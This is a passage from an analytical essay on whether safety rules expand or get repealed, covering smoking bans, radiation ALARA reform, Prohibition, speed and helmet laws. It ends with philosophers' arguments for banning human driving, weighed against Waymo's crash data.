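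Many states had deliberately limited the spread of smoking rules by passing laws that stopped communities from restricting smoking more strictly than the state did. According to the CDC, the American public health agency, eliminating these laws was a national health objective for 2010. Such limits last only while legislators want to keep them, and the number of states with these laws fell from 19 to 12 between the end of 2004 and the end of 2009.

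Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, came closer to a proper test. They asked whether city smoking laws made a state law more likely (a "snowball effect") or less likely (a "pressure valve"). City laws made state action more likely in states with professional legislatures and strong health lobbies. Elsewhere they made it less likely, presumably because the cities had already dealt with the most pressing demands. Shifting opinion could partly explain the snowball effect, because it should push city and state laws in the same direction. For the same reason, it is harder for shifting opinion to explain the pressure valve effect, which is some of the best evidence that a modest rule can prevent a larger one.

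A town can also adopt stricter safety rules because its neighbours have. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied smoking rules in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000 and found that cities learned from earlier adopters and imitated larger cities. A town that rejects an initial rule may therefore still adopt a further one later.

Smoking bans on aircraft are a clearer example of expansion, and they show that an expiry date gives legislators an occasion to widen a rule as well as to drop it. In 1988 a two-year ban took effect on American domestic flights of up to two hours. Congress extended it to nearly all domestic flights before it expired, and to international flights to and from the United States in 2000.

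### Britain's rising age limit

Britain has extended its ban on tobacco sales from children to a whole generation. It banned sales to children under 16 in 1908 and raised the age to 18 in 2007, when England also banned smoking in enclosed public places. Under the Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, even after they turn 18. The ban starts on 1 January 2027, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (updated November 2026). Adults may not buy tobacco for them either, but the law does not forbid anyone to smoke.

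This slope is unusual because the later steps are written into the statute, so no future parliament has to vote for them. The minimum age for buying cigarettes rises by a year every year, and on 1 January 2050 the youngest legal customer will be 41. Each increase affects only people who could never legally buy cigarettes.

The government is also widening other rules. On 29 October 2026 it extended the ban on sales to under-18s to nicotine products and all vapes, as the Department of Health and Social Care's *Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes* (2026) announced. Subject to consultation, ministers may ban smoking in places such as playgrounds and outside schools and hospitals, according to NHS Cheshire and Merseyside's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*. They had considered pub gardens too, but dropped the idea in November 2024 after pubs objected.

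Someone who warned in 2007 that indoor smoking bans would end in a ban on selling cigarettes to adults was therefore partly right about Britain. But more than 70 countries have comprehensive indoor smoking bans, and the University of Bath's *Tobacco control researchers welcome the landmark Tobacco and Vapes Act* names only the Maldives, in 2025, and New Zealand as having adopted a generational ban similar to Britain's. New Zealand has since repealed its ban. So at most about 3 per cent of the countries with comprehensive indoor bans have a national generational ban today. The figure was zero ten years ago and may rise, particularly if the British ban appears to succeed.

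The fall in the number of smokers probably explains much of this expansion. In 1974 nearly half of British adults smoked, and by 2024 only about one in ten did. Earlier rules helped reduce smoking, which reduced the opposition to later rules, just as a burden on new gun buyers gradually reduces the number of voters who own guns. But smoking had been falling long before the indoor bans, because people learned that it kills.

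### As low as reasonably achievable

The wording of radiation rules has hardly changed, but regulators now argue that the way the rules are applied has expanded a great deal. Since 1959 the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of specialists, has advised people who work with radiation to keep doses low even when they are within the legal limits. Its original phrase was "as low as practicable". A later version, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), became law in the United States.

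ALARA relies on the *linear no-threshold model*, which assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small the dose. If every dose does some harm, and any harm is worth preventing, there is no reason to stop before zero. The word "reasonably" is meant to be the stopping point. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants and other users of radioactive material, gave it a number. Doses are measured in rem, and an American receives about 0.6 rem a year on average, half of it from natural sources. The NRC multiplied a value of a statistical life of $9 million by the estimated chance that one rem will cause a fatal cancer:

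$9 million × 0.00058 ≈ $5,200 per person-rem

The American Institute of Physics cites a cost threshold of $5,200 per person-rem. A shield that reduces the radiation dose of 50 workers by 0.1 rem each a year saves 5 person-rem, so it is worth having if it costs less than $26,000 a year.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed rule of July 2026, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, concludes that regulators and companies often reduced doses "without a reasonable stopping point". People came to expect plants to use any available way of lowering doses. The NRC's main evidence is that plants differ widely in what they will spend to avoid a given dose, and generally spend far more than the NRC's own figure. A plant that spends $30,000 per person-rem in effect values a statistical life at about $52 million. But plants have other reasons to spend that much,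 since workers who reach the annual dose limit have to stop doing the work, and falling doses reassure neighbours.

The legal limits did not follow the same course. The international commission advised cutting the workers' limit from 5 rem a year to an average of 2. The NRC declined in 1991, and its commissioners rejected a cut again in 2012. If there was a slide, it was in how people applied a vague word.

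The NRC took this view only recently. In 2021 it refused three petitions to drop the linear model, explaining that ALARA required reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reconsider both the model and ALARA. The proposal keeps the model, because the NRC found no better one that scientists agree on, but removes ALARA from the regulations. Plants would instead take set precautions as doses approach the limits. The NRC changed its position after the president's order, though the science had changed little since 2021, which is a reason to treat its account of a slide with some caution.

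Its estimate of the savings is also surprisingly small, at about $9.5 million a year for industry. That is roughly $100,000 for each American power reactor, even if reactors received all of it. Regulators would save about $1 million more, bringing the total to the value of preventing 0.74 deaths a year at $14.2 million each. On the linear model, about 1,270 extra person-rem a year would cause that many deaths. If workers and the public together received more than that, the change would do more harm than good, unless the faster building of reactors made up for it. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, doesn't expect major changes at existing large plants but thinks companies building smaller reactors could move faster.

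The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the NRC accepts the science but abandons the principle that follows from it. The objection is partly fair, because a regulator that believes every dose does some harm needs a reason to disregard doses below the limit. The NRC could have kept the duty to hold doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) and enforced its own $5,200 figure as a ceiling, but it judged that just clarifying ALARA would not change people's habits.

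The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. The NRC's plan to abandon it was still a proposal when *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported on it in August 2026. The commission took comments until 31 August, and in July it had expected to finish within months.

### Rules that governments took back

American Prohibition expanded in steps and was then largely reversed. Temperance campaigners first won the right for towns and counties to ban alcohol, then bans in more than half the states, and in January 1919 the Eighteenth Amendment to the Constitution. Congress then defined intoxicating drink strictly enough to include beer, which surprised some of the amendment's supporters. National Prohibition began in January 1920 and ended on 5 December 1933, when a new amendment repealed it. Drinkers had evaded it, gangs had grown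 rich from it, and governments in the Depression badly wanted the tax on alcohol. States could still stay dry, and Mississippi did until 1966.

Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 mph in January 1974 to save fuel during the Arab oil embargo, by threatening to withhold highway money from states with higher limits. The limit was due to expire in mid-1975, but Congress made it permanent. Road deaths fell from about 54,000 in 1973 to about 45,000 in 1974, partly because people drove less. No lower national limit followed, though a critic might have expected such a visible success to lead to 50 mph or 45. Once fuel was plentiful again, drivers widely ignored the limit and western states resented it. Congress allowed 65 mph on rural interstate highways in 1987 and repealed the national limit in November 1995.

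The seat-belt interlock lasted little more than a year. Federal regulators required most new cars of the 1974 model year to have a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Some cars would not start because of a bag of groceries on the passenger seat. In October 1974 Congress forbade regulators to require interlocks and limited warning buzzers to eight seconds. Pressure to wear belts continued, however, and in 1984 New York became the first state to require it. Every state except New Hampshire now requires it for adults.

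Many US states relaxed their motorcycle helmet laws after the federal government stopped pressing for them. From 1967 it could withhold highway money from states without a helmet law, and by 1975 all but three states required every rider to wear a helmet. Motorcyclists' groups lobbied against the penalty, and Congress removed it in 1976. By 1980 about half the states had repealed their laws or limited them to young riders. Fewer than 20 states now require every rider to wear a helmet.

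New Zealand repealed its generational tobacco ban before it took effect. A law of December 2022 would have stopped shops from selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, the date Britain later chose. It would also have cut the number of shops selling tobacco by about 90 per cent. A new coalition took office in November 2023 and repealed the law in February 2024, citing the risk of a black market and counting on the tobacco tax to help pay for tax cuts. The coalition left New Zealand's indoor smoking bans in place.

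### What separates the two groups

| Rule | What happened | Whom it mainly protects | Who bears the burden | Votes needed to repeal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child seats | Tightened | Children | Parents, for a few years | Majority of a state legislature |
| Smoking restrictions | Widened | Bystanders, then future smokers | A shrinking minority | Majority of a legislature |
| ALARA | Tightened in practice, now under revision | Workers and neighbours | Licensed users of radiation and their customers | Majority of the NRC's commissioners |
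| Prohibition | Repealed in 1933 | Drinkers and their families | Everyone who drank | Two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states |
| 55 mph limit | Repealed in 1995 | All road users | Nearly all drivers | Majority of Congress |
| Seat-belt interlock | Ended in 1974 | The person wearing the belt | Buyers of new cars | Majority of Congress |
| Helmet laws | Weakened from 1976 | The rider | Motorcyclists | Majority of a state legislature |
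| New Zealand's tobacco ban | Repealed in 2024 | Future smokers | People born from 2009, and shops | Majority of parliament |

Most of the table fits the idea that rules expand when they prevent harm to others. The rules that grew mainly protect people who did not choose the danger, while the helmet and interlock rules that were cut back protect the people who dislike them. Helmet laws provide the best evidence because many legislatures exempted adults but kept the rule for teenagers on the same roads. The main exceptions are the 55 mph limit, which was repealed even though it protected other people, and Britain's generational ban and seat belt laws, which are among the rules that grew even though they mostly protect the people they restrict.

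The number of people inconvenienced also matters, but less than it first appears. Nearly every driver felt the 55 mph limit, and Prohibition interfered with millions of people's habits. Yet motorcyclists won despite being a small minority. They were organised and expected to keep riding, whereas parents of a toddler have little reason to form a lasting lobby, because the child will soon outgrow the car seat. Organisation doesn't guarantee success, though, since the tobacco industry was very well organised and lost.

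Visible costs best explain the interlock's repeal. A driver whose car won't start knows which rule is responsible. Customers can't identify the part of an electricity bill that pays for lower radiation doses, and few people know that car seat laws may affect family size. New Zealand's ban doesn't fit this pattern, because ministers repealed it before it affected any customers.

In these cases, how easy a rule was to repeal explains almost nothing about whether it lasted. Prohibition was the hardest to repeal and lasted less than 14 years, while no state loosened its car seat law, though a simple majority could have done so. The British parliament could repeal its tobacco ban as easily as New Zealand's parliament repealed its earlier one. ASH's *New year, new smokefree future*, published by a British campaign group a month before the ban starts, calls it "the beginning of the end for smoking".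 That may reassure supporters and alarm anyone who thought the ban was only about children.

Four yes-or-no explanations can combine in 16 ways, twice the number of cases in the table, so it would be easy to find some combination that fits all eight. The table also can't show how often safety rules expand. Three of the eight grew, but these rules are famous because they grew or collapsed, and the table omits the thousands that have stayed unchanged since the year they passed. Even if the eight were a random sample, three out of eight would be compatible with a true rate of about 9 to 76 per cent.

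To estimate how often safety laws lead to stricter ones, researchers would have to list, for example, every road-safety law that American states passed in 1975, decide in advance what would count as a stricter successor, and follow each law for several decades, comparing the states that passed it with those that did not. They would also have to count the laws that states loosened, which critics of safety rules seldom mention, and those that states tightened for good reasons.

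## The argument for banning human driving

Smoking restrictions spread partly because each one left fewer smokers to object to the next. Self-driving cars could similarly reduce the number of drivers left to object to limits on driving, and several philosophers already argue that human driving should be banned by law once these cars are safe enough. Their argument invites both complaints against safety rules, that they put preventing deaths above other values and that they lead to bans, because it starts by comparing crashes and ends with a ban on something millions of people do every day.

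### From safer cars to a ban

Two philosophers at Monash University in Australia, Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, make the argument most bluntly. In premises, it runs:

1. Cars that need no human supervision will become less dangerous to other people than cars with human drivers.
2. Anyone who then takes the wheel exposes other people to an extra risk that the journey doesn't require.
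3. People may risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who haven't consented.
4. The state may forbid needless risks of this kind, as it does with drink-driving.
5. So the state should make human driving illegal.

Sparrow and Howard expect lawsuits to start the process. Someone injured by a human driver could sue the driver for taking the wheel of a car that could have driven itself, or sue the manufacturer for fitting a wheel at all. Insurers would also charge human drivers more. But they don't expect a sudden ban, because owners keep their cars for about a decade and some love driving them. They think governments are more likely to require new cars to have no manual controls, or to forbid people to drive cars that can drive themselves. They made the argument in a submission to Australia's National Transport Commission, *Safety assurance system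 for automated vehicles*.

Everyone who drives exposes other people to some risk, so the argument must explain which risks are needless. Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, do this with a narrower principle. If two ways of reaching the same end are equally available and about equally effective and costly, people must not choose the one that puts others at significantly higher risk. They would count even a 5 or 10 per cent difference as significant. Once self-driving cars meet these conditions, Bhargava and Berkey would ban the production and sale of new conventional cars, for much the same reasons that others give for compulsory vaccination.

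Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, also conclude that the law should eventually keep human drivers out of regular traffic. They argue that the risks of traffic are not negligible and that people accept such risks only in return for some compensation. They offer motoring enthusiasts a compromise. A ban limited to regular traffic would still allow driving on closed tracks, for example.

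The American law professor Michael Dorf had reached a similar conclusion in Justia Verdict's *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?* (2016). Dorf sees a serious objection in the libertarian streak of the law, since the law lets people skydive and requires cars to be safe enough, not as safe as the safest model. But what counts as safe enough changes over time. Few cars had turn signals before the 1940s, and nobody would now defend selling a car without them. Freedom is also a better defence for people who endanger only themselves, and many of the people self-driving cars would protect are in other vehicles.

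### Are self-driving cars safer than people?

The best evidence comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported the newest figures in September.

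| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo's researchers take the human crash rates from police records for the same counties, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most. They count crashes regardless of fault. Drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to compensate, but they don't adjust the rate for serious crashes. Waymo's three serious crashes are few enough that luck could have affected the count, but if the human figure is right, the true reduction in serious crashes is probably between 85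 and 99 per cent.

An independent study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found that Waymo had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The results varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

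Sparrow and Howard point out that a car could be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than most drivers, because a small number of young or reckless drivers cause most road deaths. If a tenth of drivers cause half of all serious crashes, the rest have about 56 per cent of the average crash rate. Waymo's rate is 5 per cent of the average, or 15 per cent at the unfavourable end of the range, so its cars would still be much safer than the other nine-tenths of drivers.

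The cars might also explain the result. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe a new car whose automatic brakes prevent so many crashes that they hide its computer's poor driving. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re tested a similar possibility by comparing insurance claims. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90 per cent fewer than human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. Newer equipment therefore seems to account for little of the difference.

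None of this shows that self-driving cars in general are safer. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's rivals because they don't publish their mileage. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian under a robotaxi belonging to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, and the robotaxi dragged the victim 20 feet, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). General Motors closed Cruise the following year. Waymo's own cars drive only on roads it has already mapped, according to Quartz (2026), in cities with hardly any snow. Bhargava and Berkey's argument requires a car that can drive anywhere a person can, and no such car exists.

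### Too few miles to settle deaths

Americans have about one road death for every 74 million miles driven. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would bring 3.7 deaths, so all three of Waymo's most serious crashes could have been fatal and its death rate would still not clearly differ from the national one. Even if there had been no deaths, the probability of that happening by luck at the national rate would be about 2.5 per cent. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to compare deaths alone. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, estimates that the comparison would need about 300 million miles without a death, if human drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles. CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) argues for billions of miles in a wider range of places.

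A dispute in New York shows how a comparison based on few crashes can mislead. Researchers at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans reported that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, objects that one crash makes up a third of the evidence. If there were only three crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4. Ride-hail drivers are still a good comparison, because professional drivers set a tougher standard than a population that includes drunk and teenage drivers. Waymo says that nobody publishes the data needed to apply this standard to a wide range of crashes.

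Even so, it would be surprising if cars with so few serious crashes killed as many people as human drivers do. Waymo also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo's own simulations are weaker evidence than road deaths, but better evidence may come soon. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace its total will pass a billion in about three and a half years.

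### Fewer deaths, different victims

Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving cars, thinks the total number of deaths is the wrong way to settle the question. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that self-driving cars replace every human driver in the United States and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children hit on crossings near schools by cars that were speeding and had run a red light. He doubts the public would celebrate the 30,000 lives saved.

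Those who count only deaths would have to welcome this outcome. But if there are about 50 million schoolchildren, each would face a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000, against about 1 in 8,500 for the average American today. The children would therefore have a strong ex ante complaint. Giving a child's death extra weight wouldn't satisfy Koopman, who argues that any single weighted total lets safety gains for one group offset added risk to another. Koopman would instead require a self-driving car, at a minimum, to be no worse than human drivers overall, to avoid substantially raising the risk to any identifiable group, and to obey the rules of the road unless it has a good reason not to.

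If applied strictly, standards of this kind could block a self-driving car that saves thousands of lives because it kills a few more road workers than human drivers do. The word "substantially" gives officials some discretion, and they would have to use it, since human driving also puts pedestrians and children at risk and isn't held to the same test.

So far, Waymo's cars have not shifted injuries onto pedestrians. Pedestrian crashes make up 4 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 9 per cent of those expected with human drivers, but the company publishes no separate figures for children. Koopman also lists failures that injury counts leave out, including robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses and blocked fire engines.

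Total crashes could also rise despite a lower crash rate if people travelled more. Waymo says that its service could cause a net increase in crashes only if it raised total traffic by over 80 per cent, but that threshold seems too low. If its cars have 18 per cent of the human rate of injury crashes, they would have to travel more than five times as far as the human-driven cars they replaced before injury crashes increased. Sparrow and Howard cite an estimate that people who don't or can't drive now would add at most 14 per cent to traffic.

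Koopman and Widen's worry about shared failures bears more directly on a ban. A faulty software update or a power cut could disable or endanger hundreds of cars at once, which rarely happens with human drivers. Under a ban, a city would have no human drivers to fall back on.

### Does "safer" mean "compulsory"?

Much of the case for a ban depends on the comparison with drunk driving. Suppose that drinking makes a driver four times as likely to cause a serious crash. If a sober driver's danger to others is 1, a drunk driver's is 4 and a Waymo car's is 0.05. A pedestrian should care about how much danger a choice adds, rather than how many times it multiplies the danger. Driving sober instead of using a Waymo car multiplies the danger by 20 but adds 0.95, while drinking multiplies it by 4 and adds 3. The danger added by driving sober is about a third as large, which is still too much to ignore.

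The principle also implies that some things the law now permits are wrong. It would probably forbid motorcycles in ordinary traffic. Bhargava and Berkey say that it doesn't forbid them merely because they are dangerous to their riders, but motorcyclists also hit pedestrians. If a self-driving car could make the same journey with a twentieth of an ordinary car's danger to others, a motorcycle would have to be almost as safe for others to be allowed. It would also be wrong to buy a heavy SUV today when a smaller car would do and would be 10 per cent less likely to kill other people. After a ban on human driving, it would be wrong to travel in last year's self-driving taxi if a rival's were 10 per cent safer at the same price.

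The principle does have a stopping point, because it applies only where the safer option costs about the same and works about as well. Bhargava and Berkey count inconvenience and anything else that sets back a person's interests as a cost, which ought to include the loss of a pleasure. A rough price makes the comparison easier. The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* considers an 80 per cent cut in American road deaths. That would prevent about 32,000 deaths a year, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles, so each mile that moves from a human driver to a machine is worth

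32,000 × $14.2 million ÷ 3.2 trillion ≈ 14 cents

before counting injuries. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would have to lose more than about $1,420 a year by switching for the switch to do more harm than good. If half of those killed are the drivers themselves, who may choose their own risks, the part that other people can object to is about $710.

These sums are large compared with the fun of driving, but not compared with every other cost. If a car lasts ten years and later benefits are discounted at 7 per cent, self-driving equipment would be worth having only if it added less than about $10,000 to the price. A ban could therefore be bad for someone who commutes in a $4,000 used car, unless cheap robotaxis became available where they live. But self-driving cars would help people who can't drive.

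The value of privacy is harder to measure. Some people want a car without cameras on every side, and they want to drive it without a large company being involved. A ban would remove that choice, and it would make mass surveillance cheaper, as Volokh described with cameras on street lamps. Dorf adds that some passengers would be anxious in a driverless car even if they were safer there. Governments already let people who are afraid of flying take more dangerous journeys by road.

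Even if self-driving cars are clearly better, a duty to use them needs a separate argument. *A duty to use autonomous vehicles* points out that an option can be permissible, or even good, without the alternatives being wrong, and calls a duty to buy such a car an extraordinary claim. Kranak (2020), in *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, fails to derive a right to drive from freedom of movement but finds some consequentialist support for one. Consequences seem the right place to look, since people could still go wherever they wanted in a self-driving car.

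### Measures short of a ban

A government could get most of the safety benefit without restricting all human driving. The illustrative figures below start from 40,000 deaths a year and assume that self-driving cars are available everywhere and prevent 80 per cent of deaths. They also assume that a tenth of drivers cause half the deaths and that owners replace a twentieth of all cars each year.

| Measure | Deaths prevented a year | Who loses a choice |
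|---|---|---|
| Speed limiters that lower average speed by 5% | 7,400 | People who would speed |
| No manual controls in new cars, after five years | 8,000, and rising | Buyers of new cars |
| Self-driving cars only for the riskiest tenth of drivers | 16,000 | A tenth of drivers |
| Ban on all human driving | 32,000 | All drivers |

Speed limiters, which stop a car from exceeding a set speed or the local limit, work in cars driven by people. Since July 2024 the European Union has required new cars to have a milder device that warns speeding drivers or eases off the accelerator, and that drivers can override. Limiters are awkward for Sparrow and Howard because the public has not demanded them, even though they would save many lives, according to an estimate that uses Nilsson's fourth-power rule. Sparrow and Howard reply that a limiter takes something away from drivers, whereas a self-driving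 car frees them from a chore, so people will have less sympathy for anyone who refuses one. That may be a good prediction about voters, but it doesn't explain why a needless risk from speeding is more acceptable than one from human steering.

Banning only the most dangerous drivers achieves half the benefit of a full ban with a tenth of the loss of freedom. The Argument notes that courts now hesitate to take licences from repeat drunk drivers, and officials from elderly people who can no longer drive safely, because these people would have no other way to get to work or buy food. Cheap robotaxis would remove that excuse. But courts can identify many of the riskiest drivers only after they have hurt someone.

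A city could also close particular districts to human drivers. Waymo's figures suggest that the benefit would depend heavily on location. Human drivers have 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo operates and 0.10 in Phoenix, so replacing a mile of human driving prevents about four times as many serious crashes in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

Finally, a government could charge human drivers about 14 cents a mile. People who love driving could keep driving, but the charge would hit poor drivers hardest and would not compensate anyone killed by a human driver.

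### Allowing one without forbidding the other

The Argument favours letting people choose. It attributes the fear of a ban to a habit of treating every new thing as either forbidden or compulsory, and suggests simply not taking away anyone's car. Similar predictions often fail; a town can permit flats, for example, without banning houses. But the fear has some basis, because Sparrow and Howard, Dorf, and Müller and Gogoll all recommend banning human driving. In 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, also predicted that the law might eventually forbid cars that people drive.

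Governments have been more concerned with restricting self-driving cars than with banning human driving. When Dorf wrote in 2016, the federal government's proposed guidelines for self-driving cars did not address whether people could keep driving. The Argument's article about the fear of a ban mentions no bill that would impose one. It does report that Massachusetts and Washington State have considered banning self-driving cars unless a human driver is on board, and that a Boston city councillor, Julia Mejia, declared "strong opposition" to Waymo. In The Argument's September 2025 poll, 41 per cent of Americans wanted their own town to ban self-driving cars and 28 per cent wanted to allow them. Safety officials are more favourable. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the association of state highway safety offices complains that people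 expect self-driving cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' deadly record.

Dorf thinks the question of a ban will arise as driving becomes rarer. Public opinion could change by then, because people who stop driving have less reason to defend driving. People who drive only occasionally also lose skill, so the remaining drivers might become more dangerous, which would strengthen the case for a ban.

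It is less obvious whether a ban would be more reasonable by then. If people drove only 1 per cent of today's miles, at today's death rate, human driving would kill about 400 people a year instead of 40,000. Each mile would be just as dangerous, so the price of 14 cents would hardly change. But the remaining drivers would mostly be those who enjoyed driving most or had no affordable alternative, and they would lose more from a ban than those who had already switched.

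The best argument for acting at that stage is that a few human drivers could prevent much of the coordination possible between self-driving cars, so removing the last of them might bring a benefit out of proportion to their number. Sparrow and Howard expect cars that communicate with one another to travel closer together and cross junctions without traffic lights, and Dorf expects them to coordinate to avoid collisions. But cyclists and pedestrians would still need to cross the road. Sparrow and Howard admit that people may learn to step out in front of cars that always stop, and they find it hard to see how anyone could justify letting the cars hit them. Cities could get many of the gains by reserving certain lanes or motorways for self-driving cars and leaving other roads open to human drivers.
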